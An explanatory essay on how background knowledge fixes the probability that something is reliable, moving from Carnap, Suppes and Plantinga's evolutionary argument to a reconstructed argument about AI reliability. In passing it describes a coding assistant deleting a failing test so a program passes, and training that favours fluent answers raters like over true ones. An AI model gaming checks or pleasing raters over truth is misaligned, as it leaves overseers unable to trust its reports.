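# Which background knowledge should fix the probability that an AI system is reliable

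## Why a probability of reliability depends on what is taken as known

People often say that an artificial intelligence (AI) system is probably reliable, or probably not. Such a probability depends on what information is taken as known. An engineer who has read the test records and a regulator who has read only a summary can both reason correctly and arrive at different figures. Philosophers have studied this dependence for at least a century, mostly using dice, juries and life insurance as examples. The American philosopher Alvin Plantinga used it in a new way when he argued that, given certain assumptions about their origin, human minds are either unlikely to be reliable or have a probability of being reliable that nobody can estimate. His argument requires a rule about which knowledge to set aside, as does any similar argument about an AI system. The rule could be to use the knowledge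 of a competent assessor, the evidence humanity has at a given time, or the evidence of whoever must decide. Another view is that no single body of knowledge is the right one.

### What the formula contains

Probability theory writes "the probability of A given B" as P(A | B). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) gives the usual definition, a ratio:

P(A | B) = P(A and B) / P(B), provided that P(B) is greater than 0.

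If a fair die has landed odd, the probability that it shows a one is 1/6 divided by 1/2, or 1/3. For an AI system, the relevant probability is P(R | H and K). R is the proposition that the system is reliable, in a stated sense and over a stated domain. H is the hypothesis under discussion, for instance that a certain kind of training produced the system. K is the background knowledge, everything else that the argument takes as given. H and K have the same role in the formula, but an arguer compares the probability of R if H is true with its probability if H is false, while holding K fixed.

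If K already contains R, then P(R | H and K) is 1 for every H, so no hypothesis about the system's origin can make a difference. This is why Plantinga has to keep our existing belief in our own reliability out of K. But if very little is left in K, there may be no figure to give.

P stands here for epistemic probability, the degree to which a body of evidence supports a proposition. The Stanford entry distinguishes this from a person's degree of confidence and from physical chance, which doesn't depend on what anyone thinks. A radium atom has a chance of decaying within the year, and an AI system that picks its words partly at random has a chance of giving a particular answer. Whether a finished system answers correctly at least 95% of the time over a fixed domain is already settled, so the chance that it does is 1 or 0, but the epistemic probability may be anywhere in between. Timothy Williamson,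 whom the entry quotes, makes the same point about laws of nature, saying that a proposed law can be quite improbable on present evidence although its chance of being true is 1. He adds that the evidence may count strongly against a hypothesis of which everyone is irrationally certain, so epistemic probability also differs from confidence.

Some philosophers doubt that evidence supports propositions to any definite degree. Frank Ramsey wrote in 1926 that he could not discern such relations of support and that other people disagreed about them. Even someone who accepts these relations needs more than K to arrive at a probability. Rudolf Carnap (1955), in *Statistical and Inductive Probability*, shows this with four balls drawn from an urn, each black or white. The first three are black, white, black. If each of the sixteen possible sequences has the same initial weight, the probability that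 the fourth ball is black is 1/2. If each of the five possible totals of black balls has the same initial weight instead, the probability is 3/5. Two people with the same evidence can therefore assign different probabilities, so agreeing on K removes only one source of dispute over R, though in many cases it is the largest.

"Reliable" is ambiguous as well. It can mean that most of a system's statements in some domain are true, or that the system behaves as its developers intend across the conditions in which people use it. A system can be reliable in one sense without being reliable in the other. A coding assistant that deletes a failing test to make a program pass, then accurately reports the deletion, has made a true statement about something nobody wanted it to do. A shop's chatbot built to exaggerate the merits of the goods behaves exactly as its developers intend but makes many false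 statements. Checking statements requires an answer key, while checking conduct requires knowing what the developers intended, which they may never have written down, and running trials under conditions like those of use. A K full of examination scores can therefore provide a lot of evidence about a system's statements and very little about its conduct.

### One diagnosis and several correct numbers

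Suppose a hospital's diagnostic system is right in 90% of all cases. One fifth of the cases come from an old scanner, and the system is right in only 60% of those. Out of 1,000 cases, it gets 900 right, including 120 of the 200 from the old scanner. It therefore gets 780 of the other 800 right, or 97.5%. The probability that a particular patient's diagnosis is correct is 90% if we don't know which scanner was used, 60% if we know it was the old one, and 97.5% if we know it wasn't.

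| What a person knows | Probability that this diagnosis is correct |
|---|---|
| Only the overall record | 0.90 |
| The record for each scanner, but not which scanner made this image | 0.90 |
| The record for each scanner, and that the old one made this image | 0.60 |
| The record for each scanner, and that a newer one made this image | 0.975 |

Each of these people has calculated correctly. The figure in the second row is the weighted average of the two that follow it: 0.2 × 0.60 + 0.8 × 0.975 = 0.90. Carnap gives a parallel example with a die. An observer who knows only that the die is a regular cube should give each face a probability of 1/6. So should an observer who also knows that the die is heavily loaded towards one face, but not which one. A third observer, who knows that the load favours the ace, should give the ace more than 1/6. Carnap concludes that this sort of probability cannot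 be a property of the die, because the die is the same for all three observers.

Experience will not show that the 0.90 is mistaken either, since someone who says 0.90 for every patient will find that about 90% of the diagnoses are right. But the 0.90 is not a good guide to action. Suppose that a second reading by a radiologist costs 15 units and catches every error, and that a missed error costs 100. A manager who cannot tell which machine a scan came from will order no second readings, because the expected loss of 10 per patient is less than 15. A manager who can tell will order one for each scan from the old machine, where the expected loss without it is 40, and none for the others, where it is 2.5. The 0.90 was correct relative to its K, but a larger K that included the machine would have reduced the average cost per patient from 10 to 5.

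This example concerns a single diagnosis, whereas R is a claim about a system. Suppose that every clinic has one scanner, that one clinic in five has the old model, and that R says the system is right at least 95% of the time at this clinic. Someone who does not know which scanner the clinic owns should give R a probability of 0.8, and someone who does know should give it 0 or 1. The 0.90 was a success rate, whereas the 0.8 is the probability that the success rate at this clinic is high enough. P(R | H and K) is also a probability of this second kind. A developer can also write the scanner into R, by claiming only that the system is reliable on images from newer machines, but this changes the question without changing what anyone knows.

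### Total evidence and the choice of a class

Carnap's requirement of total evidence is that anyone applying a probability should take as given all the relevant evidence available. Under this rule, a doctor who knows that the old scanner made the image should not keep quoting 0.90. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* explains that Carnap assigned the requirement to the methodology of induction. The requirement does not follow from the mathematics, because 0.90 and 0.60 are both true conditional probabilities and no theorem determines which to act on.

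Patrick Suppes (1966), in *Probabilistic Inference and the Concept of Total Evidence*, distrusts the requirement to use all the available evidence. In his example, Jones is between fifty and sixty years old, and people of that age have probability r of living another fifteen years. Jones is also between fifty-five and sixty-five, and for people of that age the probability is a lower figure, s. The standard reply is that neither inference uses everything we know, since the premises together put Jones between fifty-five and sixty. Suppes objects that people forecast the weather without listing their evidence, and that anyone who knows Jones personally might find it impossible to set out all they know about him. He also finds it suspicious that deductive logic has no such requirement. His solution is to state each probability together with its evidence. The probability is r given the first age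 range and s given the second, and these two statements do not conflict.

That resolves the contradiction, but it doesn't settle what premium Jones's insurer should charge. For that purpose, some version of the requirement seems hard to avoid, even if nobody can write down the total evidence. The practical complaint still matters for AI, because a developer's test logs may be too long for any one person to read.

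Jones's case also illustrates the reference-class problem. A reference class is a set of cases whose frequency we use as the probability for a particular case, and any case belongs to many such classes, with different frequencies. People usually treat this as a difficulty for the view that probabilities are frequencies. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that other accounts of probability have their own versions of it, at least those informative enough to guide reasoning. He thinks part of the problem goes away once we accept that probability is fundamentally conditional, so that "the probability that Jones survives" is incomplete until someone adds the condition. He concedes that this leaves open which of the many conditional probabilities should guide us. Calling the figure a personal credence does not settle that question because, as *Reference Class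 Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) argues, one must still ask which objective considerations should constrain the credence.

Choosing a class is different from choosing a body of evidence. A class is a set of cases, and the frequency within it doesn't depend on what anyone knows, whereas a body of evidence is a set of propositions that somebody takes to be true. A radiographer may know that the old scanner made the image, that the patient is over eighty and that the scan took place at night. Even with that evidence fixed, she has to choose between the 60% for the old scanner, the rate for patients over eighty, and the rate for patients over eighty scanned at night on the old machine, of whom there may have been three. If she keeps narrowing the class, she ends with one that contains only this scan, where the frequency is 0 or 1 and she cannot tell which. Conversely,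 two doctors may both start from the 60% but have different evidence, because one of them has also heard that a radiologist confirmed the diagnosis.

The two choices are nonetheless closely related. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Interpretations of Probability*, Hájek calls the reference-class problem analogous to Carnap's problem about total evidence. He writes that, intuitively, all the relevant evidence determines the right class, but it is unclear which evidence is relevant until one already has some probabilities. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* argues that statistical tools can reduce the problem for someone who makes many predictions at once, though they cannot solve it for one individual. Such tools could help a hospital with a million scans, but someone who asks whether one new AI system is reliable has an individual case. That person can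 group the system with others from the same developer, others with similar training, or others that passed the same tests.

### Defeaters

K also changes over time, and some additions to it, which epistemologists call defeaters, remove the justification for a belief someone already holds. McGrath recounts in *Undercutting Defeat* that John Pollock distinguished two types. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the belief is false. An undercutting defeater is a reason to think the ground for the belief does not support it, which leaves open whether the belief is true.

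Suppose a doctor believes that a patient has a tumour because a diagnostic system reported one. A clean biopsy would rebut her belief, because it is evidence against a tumour. Learning that a technician had given the system another patient's scan would undercut her belief. This is not evidence against a tumour, but it returns her to where she was before the system gave any answer. Learning that the image came from the old scanner would only partly undercut her belief, because the probability that the diagnosis is right would drop from 0.90 to 0.60 and the diagnosis would still be some evidence of a tumour. McGrath treats such a reduction in support as defeat too. The same distinction applies to R. Repeated failures in use rebut the belief that a system is reliable, whereas discovering that its training data contained the test questions undercuts a belief based on the test score.

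Scott Sturgeon has argued that an undercutting defeater works only when combined with a belief about what one's own belief is based on, a challenge that *Pollock and Sturgeon on defeaters* (2018) addresses. Whether or not he is right, a doctor who found the tumour by biopsy can ignore any news about the scanner. The same fact can therefore defeat one person's belief in R but not another's, depending on what other evidence each has.

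### Whose K should a public argument use?

When a speaker mentions no evidence, Carnap says, we should take the probability as relative to all the relevant information available to that speaker. This is a natural default for a person who speaks only for herself. In his example, a juror who calls the defendant very probably innocent means this relative to the trial evidence and any general knowledge that bears on it. Courts partly fix K by rule, so that jurors with different private information can all answer the same question.

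No such rule governs a published argument about the reliability of an AI system. The writer may be a developer with test records that readers cannot see, and some readers will have watched the system fail in ways that the developer never recorded. If the writer uses everything she knows, her readers cannot check her figure. The University of Kent's *What should be reported in medical diagnosis and prediction?* describes a patient in the same position. Her doctor expects her to survive two more years, but she can draw no precise conclusion until she learns how the doctor reached that estimate. If the writer uses only what all her readers already know, she may report 0.90 even though she has seen the label on the scanner.

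Somebody can at least read the label on a scanner. An AI system is opaque, in that people don't know how its internal workings produce its outputs, and this may mean that nobody has the corresponding information. Carnap's requirement to use the total evidence does not settle whose knowledge counts, because the Stanford entry on his inductive logic describes that evidence as that of the scientist "or her scientific community", and a developer and her field can know very different things. Anyone who tells the public that a system is probably reliable has to say whether the probability is based on her own knowledge, her field's, or that of the reader deciding whether to use the system.

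## How Plantinga chooses the background knowledge in his argument about human minds

Plantinga's argument makes it unusually hard to say whose knowledge should count, because the people who would supply that knowledge are the ones whose minds are in question. He first published the argument in 1991, devoted a chapter of his book *Warrant and Proper Function* to it in 1993, and has revised it several times since. The argument concerns two beliefs that many people hold together. In *Evolution versus Naturalism*, Plantinga defines naturalism (N) as the belief that "there is no such person as God or anything like God". Evolution (E) is the proposition that "we have evolved according to the suggestions of contemporary evolutionary theory". He does not object to E on its own, since he thinks God could have guided evolution.

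R is the proposition that "our cognitive faculties are reliable". These faculties include memory, perception and reason. Plantinga calls a faculty reliable, roughly, if the great bulk of the beliefs it produces are true. He adds in a note that a thermometer stuck at 72 degrees isn't reliable even in a town where the temperature is nearly always 72, so reliability also depends on what beliefs a faculty would produce if things were different.

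Hendricks and Anderson (2020), in *Does the Evolutionary Argument Against Naturalism Defeat God's Beliefs?*, reproduce the steps from his version of 2011. In slightly shortened form they are:

1. P(R | N and E) is low.
2. Someone who accepts N and E, and sees how low this probability is, thereby gains a defeater for R.
3. A defeater for R also defeats everything else she takes herself to believe, N and E among them.
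4. If accepting N and E gives someone a defeater for N and E, then the combination defeats itself and nobody can rationally accept it.

Plantinga concludes that nobody can rationally accept N and E together. Strictly, this follows only for people who have seen that the probability is low. He thinks the argument works equally well if the probability is inscrutable, meaning that we cannot estimate it even roughly. Suppose you buy a thermometer and then learn that the factory's owner deliberately makes some of his instruments unreliable. You can't say how likely yours is to work, but you would stop trusting it. Whether a low or inscrutable probability defeats a belief is a separate dispute, which Merricks (2002) addresses in *Conditional Probability and Defeat*.

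### Why K cannot be everything we believe

Plantinga's formula doesn't include background knowledge (K), but nobody can estimate the probability that our faculties are reliable (R), given naturalism (N) and evolution (E), without drawing on other beliefs. Plantinga agrees with the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid that all of us believe R by instinct. If we made the obvious choice and let K be everything we believe, K would therefore include R, and the probability of R would be 1 whatever our origin. Removing only R from K would change little, because we also believe that our memories, measurements and textbooks are mostly right.

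Plantinga (2000), in *An Evolutionary Argument Against Naturalism*, counts facts about the faculties themselves as relevant: how they originated, whether anyone designed them and with what aim, what constraints governed their development, and what purpose they have, if any. He does not count facts such as the population of China. He applies this test to David Hume, whom he reads as having no view about where human minds came from. Hume cannot list all the possible origins or say how likely each one is, and for many of them he cannot say how likely R would be given that origin. The probability of R given the relevant facts is therefore inscrutable for him, and Plantinga concludes that Hume has a defeater for R even though Hume does not accept naturalism.

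He supports this with a story about a space traveller who finds something like a radio on a distant planet. It emits English sentences about things she knows nothing about, such as the current weather in Beijing and whether Caesar ate eggs on the morning he crossed the Rubicon. She believes them at first, but then realises that she has no idea who made the device or what it is for. Plantinga says this gives her a reason to stop believing them.

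Plantinga adds the qualification "in the absence of investigation". The traveller could call Earth and ask about the weather in Beijing, and enough correct reports would give her good evidence that the radio is reliable. Nobody can check all her own faculties this way, because she would have to use them to do it. Plantinga imagines a naturalist who goes to a laboratory for a cognitive check-up. She would be relying on those same faculties when she believed that the laboratory existed and had passed her. He quotes Reid's remark that if a man's honesty is in question, it would be ridiculous to ask him whether he is honest. For the same reason, Plantinga says, our instinctive belief in R cannot count as further information in its favour.

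### Creatures a lot like us

To estimate P(R | N and E), Plantinga asks us to imagine a population of "creatures a lot like us" on an Earth-like planet. They form beliefs, reason and change their minds, and they have evolved by the mechanisms that biologists describe, without guidance from God or anyone else. He wants the probability "specified not to us, but to them", to avoid "interspecific chauvinism". O'Connor (2020), in *An Evolutionary Argument Against Naturalism?*, reports that the reason in *Warrant and Proper Function* was "to avoid irrelevant distractions". Neither phrase mentions background knowledge, so describing this step as a choice of K is a reconstruction, but the step does change what K contains. We have no instinctive belief about whether these creatures are reliable, so nothing in our K settles the matter in advance. K still includes logic, evolutionary theory and the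 description of the creatures, but not the record of human science or anything we know about how our own beliefs lead to our actions.

Natural selection favours creatures that behave in ways that help them survive and reproduce, so Plantinga thinks the probability depends on how the creatures' beliefs are related to their behaviour. He distinguishes four possibilities. The first is that beliefs have no effect on behaviour. The second is that beliefs affect behaviour through their physical properties, as structures of neurons, but not through their content, which is what the creature believes. Neels (2021), in *Interpreting the Probabilities in Plantinga's Evolutionary Argument Against Naturalism*, repeats an example of this that Plantinga takes from Fred Dretske, in which someone reads a poem so loudly that a glass breaks, whatever the words mean. The third possibility is that content affects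 behaviour but harms the creature. The fourth is that content affects behaviour and helps the creature survive, which is the common-sense view of our own case.

On the first two possibilities, selection cannot favour true beliefs over false ones, and Plantinga puts the probability of R at about 0.2. He thinks the third so unlikely that he ignores it. Even on the fourth, he argues, true beliefs are less likely than one might expect, because desires also help to cause actions. A prehistoric man called Paul might run from a tiger because he wants to be eaten but thinks this tiger won't eat him, or because he thinks the tiger is the signal to start a race. Paul might even believe that every plant and animal is a witch. Nearly all his beliefs would then be false, but he could still tell which plants and animals are good to eat.

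Plantinga nonetheless allows R a probability of about 0.9 if content guides behaviour and helps the creatures survive. Call this possibility C. He thinks C has a probability of only about 0.3 given N and E, because if a belief is a structure of neurons, its physical properties seem to do all the work of moving muscles. This gives:

P(R | N and E) = 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.41

Plantinga calls the idea of an exact calculation laughable and offers these numbers only as illustrations. They still matter because he counts any probability below one half as low. In a note, he says that if C and its denial are equally likely, the result is about 0.55. That is above one half, so the first premise is false on that estimate.

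Plantinga also calculates a far smaller probability. If selection does not depend on whether a belief is true, each belief has about an even chance of being true. The probability that at least three quarters of 1,000 independent beliefs are true is then less than 10⁻⁵⁸. But one faculty's beliefs are unlikely to be independent. Paul's beliefs about witches, for example, are all false for the same reason. If all 1,000 beliefs were true or false together, the probability that at least three quarters were true would be about one half.

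Plantinga has to extend his conclusion about the creatures to human beings. He argues that we are relevantly like them because our faculties have the same kind of origin, so whatever attitude is sensible towards their reliability is sensible towards ours. An insurer similarly infers the prospects of one person, such as Jones in Suppes's example, from the death rate of that person's age group. Let R* be the proposition that the creatures are reliable, and K* what we know about them. P(R* | N and E and K*) can be low while P(R | N and E and K) is high, if K contains relevant facts about us that K* lacks about them. Plantinga therefore needs a reason for leaving such facts out of K.

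### What kind of probability this is

Plantinga could avoid choosing background knowledge if the probability that human minds are reliable, given naturalism and evolution, were objective, meaning that it was fixed by naturalism and evolution regardless of what anyone knows. In *Warrant and Proper Function* he wrote that either an objective or an epistemic probability would serve but that he preferred the objective one, and Neels notes that he repeated this preference in 2011. O'Connor points to Plantinga's suggestion that the two would agree here anyway, because the epistemic probability would follow whatever we conjecture the objective probability to be.

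Hendricks and Anderson report a difficulty that Tyler Wunder raised in 2015 for the objective reading. Plantinga holds that if God exists, he exists necessarily. If God does exist, then, naturalism is necessarily false and its objective probability is 0. P(R | N and E) is then undefined rather than low, because the definition of conditional probability would require dividing by 0. If P(R | N and E) does have a value, naturalism is at least possible, and on Plantinga's assumptions God necessarily does not exist. According to Wunder, Plantinga conceded the point in correspondence and suggested reading the probability as epistemic.

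Neels reaches a similar result for three objective interpretations, on which a probability is a frequency, a tendency, or a proportion of possible worlds. He argues that taking conditional probability as basic doesn't help, because the value remains undefined or, if we stipulate one, is 1. Hendricks proposes replacing N with the weaker proposition that neither God nor anything like him intervened to ensure that his creatures' faculties are reliable. Naturalists have to accept this proposition, and it is consistent with God's existence, so Wunder's difficulty does not arise. The replacement does not affect the choice of K.

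In chapter 9 of *Warrant and Proper Function*, Plantinga divides epistemic probability into an objective component, that the evidence makes the proposition objectively probable, and a normative component, which concerns how confident it is rational to be. He identifies the normative component of the probability of A given B with the range of degrees of belief in A that a rational person could have if she believed B and was aware that she believed it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Proper Functionalism* lists the chapter among theories that explain such notions by the proper functioning of our faculties, so the rational person here is a human being whose mind works as it should.

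On an account of this kind, different sorts of creatures could have different epistemic probabilities. An essay published by Internet Infidels discusses this using Nelson Goodman's invented colour word "grue", which applies to things that are green if someone examines them before a certain date and blue otherwise. Humans find "green" natural and "grue" very hard to use, but the reverse could be true of other creatures. What those creatures ought to expect from a given body of evidence could then differ greatly from what we ought to expect. Agreement on K would not be enough to fix a probability, because the probability would also depend on the kind of mind assessing the evidence.

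The account also suggests why the imaginary population is useful. A person whose mind works properly believes by instinct that her own faculties are reliable, whatever she thinks about their origin. If that conviction counted, her degree of belief in R would be high on every hypothesis. She has no such conviction about creatures on another planet, so asking about them shows what N and E alone would lead her to expect. Plantinga doesn't present the step this way, but this reading connects his two ideas.

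Otte (2006), in *Counterfactuals and epistemic probability*, criticises any definition of epistemic probability based on what someone would believe in other circumstances. He argues that a certain kind of counterfactual situation raises a problem for such definitions, and that Plantinga is mistaken about the role of warrant, the quality that makes a true belief knowledge. Wunder also doubts that Plantinga's account can support the argument if the probability is epistemic.

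Neels objects that an epistemic reading makes the first premise depend on who is considering it. On the standard Bayesian view, a person's initial probabilities need only obey the rules of probability theory, so she may start out nearly certain of C, the claim that the content of her beliefs guides her behaviour and helps her survive. If she gives C a probability of 0.95 and accepts Plantinga's other figures, P(R | N and E) is 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.2, or 0.865. Plantinga might object to her starting point by appealing to the principle of indifference, which gives equal probabilities to alternatives when we know no reason to prefer one.

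Neels answers that Plantinga cannot use the principle of indifference, because he holds that people can properly believe in God without inferring God's existence from anything. Neels argues that the principle would limit someone with no inferred reason for or against God's existence to a probability of 0.5. This argument overlooks beliefs that have grounds other than inference, such as someone's belief that there is a tree in front of her because she sees it. But Neels also points out that a naturalist could hold C without argument. Given what he says about belief in God, Plantinga seems to have no grounds to object. Once C is in the naturalist's K, P(R | N and E and K) is no longer low.

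### What the imagined population leaves out

O'Connor wonders whether considering the imagined creatures instead of ourselves removes every presumption of reliability. He thinks we can reasonably suppose that our own faculties are basically reliable, although we arguably have no non-circular evidence for this. If so, he isn't sure it would be wrong to presume the same about other creatures whom we observe apparently acting on true beliefs. He thinks Plantinga can avoid the problem by adding that the creatures need not live in a world like ours. In some possible worlds everyone is radically deceived, and we aren't entitled to presume reliability there.

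But this makes it harder for Plantinga to apply his conclusion about the creatures to humans. He put them on a planet like Earth, and the less their world resembles ours, the less we can infer about ourselves from a low probability of R for them. He could say that the only resemblance he needs is a shared kind of origin, but that would assume that nothing else we know about ourselves bears on R.

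In *Plantinga's Probability Arguments Against Evolutionary Naturalism*, Fitelson and Sober (1998) object that Plantinga never defends his claim in *Warrant and Proper Function* that a person who accepts N and E "has no other information about R". She might think that R needs no support from any theory, or that something else supports it. The chance of drawing the seven of diamonds from a standard pack is 1 in 52, but a person who has just drawn it doesn't doubt that she did or conclude that the pack wasn't standard. Similarly, a naturalist could accept that reliable minds were an unlikely product of evolution and still believe, on all her evidence, that evolution produced them.

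Their criticism of a preliminary argument in the same chapter turns on a confusion about K. There Plantinga tried to show that N and E are probably false given R, using Bayes' theorem:

P(N and E | R) = P(R | N and E) × P(N and E) / P(R)

Plantinga set P(R), the probability that human cognitive faculties are reliable, close to 1 because he believes they are. He took P(R | N and E), the probability of R given naturalism and evolution, to be low. He also treated theism and naturalism with evolution as the only serious alternatives, with comparable probabilities. Fitelson and Sober show that these claims are inconsistent if "comparable" means about equally probable. If each alternative has a probability of 0.5, and R has a probability of 0.2 given naturalism with evolution and 0.95 given theism, then P(R) is only about 0.58. Plantinga suggested to them that "comparable" could mean only that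 we do not believe the two probabilities to be very different. They replied that his figures are then consistent only if theism is almost certain before anyone considers R.

Plantinga has since thanked them and acknowledged that his statement of this argument confused the probability of R by itself with the probability of R given our background knowledge. In effect, he had used a K that contained R in one part of the formula and a K without R in another. He says this does not affect the main argument, which does not use P(R) in this way.

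Fitelson and Sober also think Plantinga's estimate leaves out facts about evolution. He compares true beliefs with any false ones that would produce the same behaviour, but natural selection can work only on variants that occurred. Zebras don't fire machine guns at lions because no zebra ever had a machine gun, not because running away works better. Plantinga would need evidence that beliefs about witch-trees were among the variants available to our ancestors, and Fitelson and Sober see no reason to think he could find it.

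They add that Plantinga infers too much from the idea that selection depends only on behaviour. A low barometer reading raises the probability of rain if we don't know whether a storm is coming, but not once we know that one is. Similarly, once we know that a set of beliefs produces adaptive behaviour, its truth may make no further difference to whether it evolves. True beliefs may still be more likely to evolve than false ones, because they may be more likely to produce adaptive behaviour.

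Fitelson and Sober would also replace R with a list of propositions, R1 to Rn, each stating how reliable people are about one subject. Human beings seem to be good at simple perception, but psychologists have found systematic errors in how they reason. Plantinga did not object to dividing R this way. But a long list can have a low probability even on a good theory. If a theory gives each of 100 independent items a probability of 0.99, it gives the whole list a probability of only about 0.37. A low probability for the list therefore counts against evolution only if theism gives the list a higher one, and theism would have to predict our systematic errors as well as our successes. Fitelson and Sober also point out that a defeater for "at least 90% of our beliefs are true" need not defeat "at least 50% are true". Plantinga's third step, from R to every belief a person holds, would need a defeater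 for much weaker claims than R.

### The conditionalization problem

A naturalist might grant that P(R | N and E) is low but say that she also believes some further proposition X, and that P(R | N and E and X) is high. Plantinga calls the question of which propositions she may use in this way the conditionalization problem. If X is admissible, it is a "defeater-deflector", which prevents N and E from defeating R. A defeater-defeater, by contrast, restores a belief that someone has already lost. In his example of a defeater-defeater, I believe that you swim well because you are a lifeguard, and then learn that you are Frisian and that 45% of Frisian lifeguards swim badly. If I later discover that you graduated from a school that requires excellent swimming, I can again believe that you swim well. If I had known about the school all along, that knowledge would have been a deflector, because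 the statistic would never have defeated my belief.

X cannot be R itself. Hendricks and Anderson recall Plantinga's example of a drug called XX, which makes cognitive faculties unreliable in 95% of the people who take it. Someone who learns that she has taken XX cannot reassure herself by adding R to her evidence and noting that the probability of R is now 1. If she could, Plantinga says, no belief could be defeated. He also excludes any proposition logically equivalent to R, such as "R or 2 + 1 = 4", and any proposition that entails R when combined with N, with E, or with "N or E". One such proposition is "if naturalism is true, our faculties are reliable", which together with N entails R.

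These exclusions are only necessary conditions, and Plantinga admits that he cannot easily give a complete rule. They still leave a good deal in K. They do not rule out C, the common-sense view that the content of our beliefs guides our behaviour and helps us survive, because C is not equivalent to R and does not entail it, with or without N and E. On his more generous estimate, P(R | N and E and C) is 0.9. The exclusions also do not rule out the fact that spacecraft have reached distant planets when engineers calculated that they would. That success would be surprising if human measurement and reasoning were unreliable, but it does not entail that most human beliefs are true.

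Plantinga has a more general reason for excluding such things from K. He says the naturalist should stop believing R "unless he has some other information", and adds in a note that the naturalist can't have any, because it would consist of beliefs produced by faculties whose reliability he already has a defeater for. But whether N and E defeat R depends on what else is in K, so Plantinga can't assume that they do when deciding what goes into K. Reid's point about the dishonest man applies to someone who has already lost confidence in her faculties, but it doesn't show that she should have lost it.

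The drug example gives a better reason for excluding them. A woman who has taken XX may remember being right about many things, but few people would let her count those memories as evidence, since the drug may have produced them. So people sometimes have to set aside what their own faculties tell them. But her 95% comes from what happened to other people who took the drug. Nobody has observed a sample of evolved populations and counted the reliable ones. The low value of P(R | N and E) rests instead on philosophical estimates such as the 0.3 for C, which seem a weaker reason to discard so much other evidence.

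A principle Plantinga proposed earlier also raises a problem for his argument. Fitelson and Sober report that, in an unpublished 1994 manuscript, he proposed that B does not defeat A for someone who rationally believes that her warrant for B derives from her warrant for A. Many naturalists believe in evolution because of scientific work that they could not trust if their faculties were unreliable. If they rationally believe that their warrant for E therefore derives from their warrant for R, it seems to follow that N and E do not defeat R for them.

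Hendricks and Anderson show that it is also hard to say which propositions beg the question. If a mind that nobody made reliable is unlikely to be reliable, then God seems to have a defeater for all his own beliefs, since nobody made his mind reliable. He might reply that he is omniscient, but omniscience entails R, the claim that his mind is reliable, so by Plantinga's standard he apparently cannot use it. If God is necessarily omniscient, though, R is a necessary truth about him. Every proposition entails every necessary truth, so a ban on propositions that entail R would leave him no admissible evidence. Hendricks and Anderson suggest banning only propositions that entail R in a non-trivial way, but they disagree with each other about whether the puzzle has a solution.

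Plantinga has also offered a narrower version of the argument, quoted in Evolving Thoughts' *Plantinga's EAAN revisited*, in which R is only the claim that our faculties are reliable "with respect to metaphysical beliefs". Naturalism is a metaphysical belief, so the argument still threatens it. Neels finds this version plausible. Selection should favour accurate beliefs about which mushrooms are safe, since people who are too trusting poison themselves and people who are too suspicious go hungry. But someone running from a tiger gains nothing by knowing whether it is a three-dimensional object that persists through time or a four-dimensional one extended through it.

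Restricting R in this way allows much more into K. A naturalist can include what she knows about human eyesight, memory and engineering without assuming the proposition in dispute. But she could include a record of success in metaphysics only if she could tell which metaphysical beliefs had been correct, and metaphysicians have no agreed list of right answers to check them against.

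## What changes when the argument is about AI systems

Plantinga's naturalist has to use her own mind to judge whether it is reliable. Someone who wonders whether an AI system is reliable is usually judging something other than her own mind, and this difference matters more than any similarity between training and evolution.

No published work appears to apply Plantinga's argument to the reliability of AI systems. Two papers come close but address other questions. In *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, Dale and Saad (2024) ask what follows for AI if evolution has given humans mistaken values. In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) examine arguments that large language models have no minds, including some that start from how developers train the models. The argument below is therefore a reconstruction that neither Plantinga nor these writers have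 put forward.

### The argument in three steps

Let T be the system's training history, the proposition that a given kind of training, on given kinds of data and feedback, produced it. The argument then runs:

1. Relative to T and a K that omits the system's own record, the probability of R is low or inscrutable.
2. Someone who knows only this should not believe R.
3. So R needs support from further evidence.

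The case for the first premise follows Plantinga's reasoning about evolution. Natural selection favours creatures whose behaviour helps them survive, whatever they believe, and training similarly changes a system so that its outputs score better, whatever internal process produces them. A language model usually begins by learning to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in text that people have written. Human raters may then compare its answers, and further training makes the kind they prefer more likely. Neither prediction accuracy nor rater preference directly measures truth or good aims. A system that gives true answers and one that gives whatever answers raters like will score equally well as long as the raters like true answers.

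Let G be the proposition that scoring well in this kind of training goes together with being reliable. Then:

P(R | T and K) = P(R | G and T and K) × P(G | T and K) + P(R | not-G and T and K) × P(not-G | T and K)

Suppose R has a probability of 0.9 if G is true and 0.2 if it is false, the figures Plantinga used for his own two cases. The overall probability of R is then 0.27 if G has a probability of 0.1, and 0.83 if G has a probability of 0.9. Someone who has no idea how closely the scores follow reliability therefore can't say whether R is more likely than not. Some writers try to show that the figure is low by counting the possible systems that would score equally well, but that requires assumptions about what goes on inside them.

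Dale and Saad give an example, adapted from the philosopher Richard Joyce, that helps with the second premise. You believe baobab trees are native to Australia, and then discover that someone gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. You no longer have any justification for the belief. Similarly, a person may believe a chatbot is reliable because its answers are fluent and confident. If she learns that raters prefer such answers even when they cannot check them, she has an undercutting defeater, because the training would have produced fluent and confident answers whether or not the system was reliable.

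She might reply that people ordinarily trust a speaker who seems to know the subject, without first asking for evidence. Grzankowski and colleagues defend a similar default about minds. They think that if something behaves as though it has a mind, we should suppose it does until we find a special reason not to. But having a mind does not make a speaker reliable, and they accept that evidence can override the default. Information about how a speaker came to sound knowledgeable seems to be the sort of evidence that could override a default of trust.

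### Why the conclusion is weaker than Plantinga's

Plantinga claims that naturalism and evolution give those who accept them a defeater for R "that can't be defeated", since any evidence against the defeater would come from the same faculties whose reliability is in doubt. The conclusion about AI is only that R needs further evidence. Nothing in the argument suggests that we can't get that evidence, for example by using a calculator to check a system's arithmetic.

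*Its No Illusion* adds a detail to the story of the drug XX that shows the difference. The 5% of people whom the drug leaves unharmed have a protective gene. The narrator, who believes he has taken XX, then seems to receive a telephone call from his physician telling him that he has the gene. But a man in his condition might have imagined the call, and the author had thought that the narrator should go on withholding belief. Someone assessing an AI system is in the position of the physician, who hasn't taken the drug and so can believe the test result she reads.

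The argument about AI isn't self-refuting either. An assessor can learn T from the developer's documents and staff, so doubting the system gives her no reason to doubt T.

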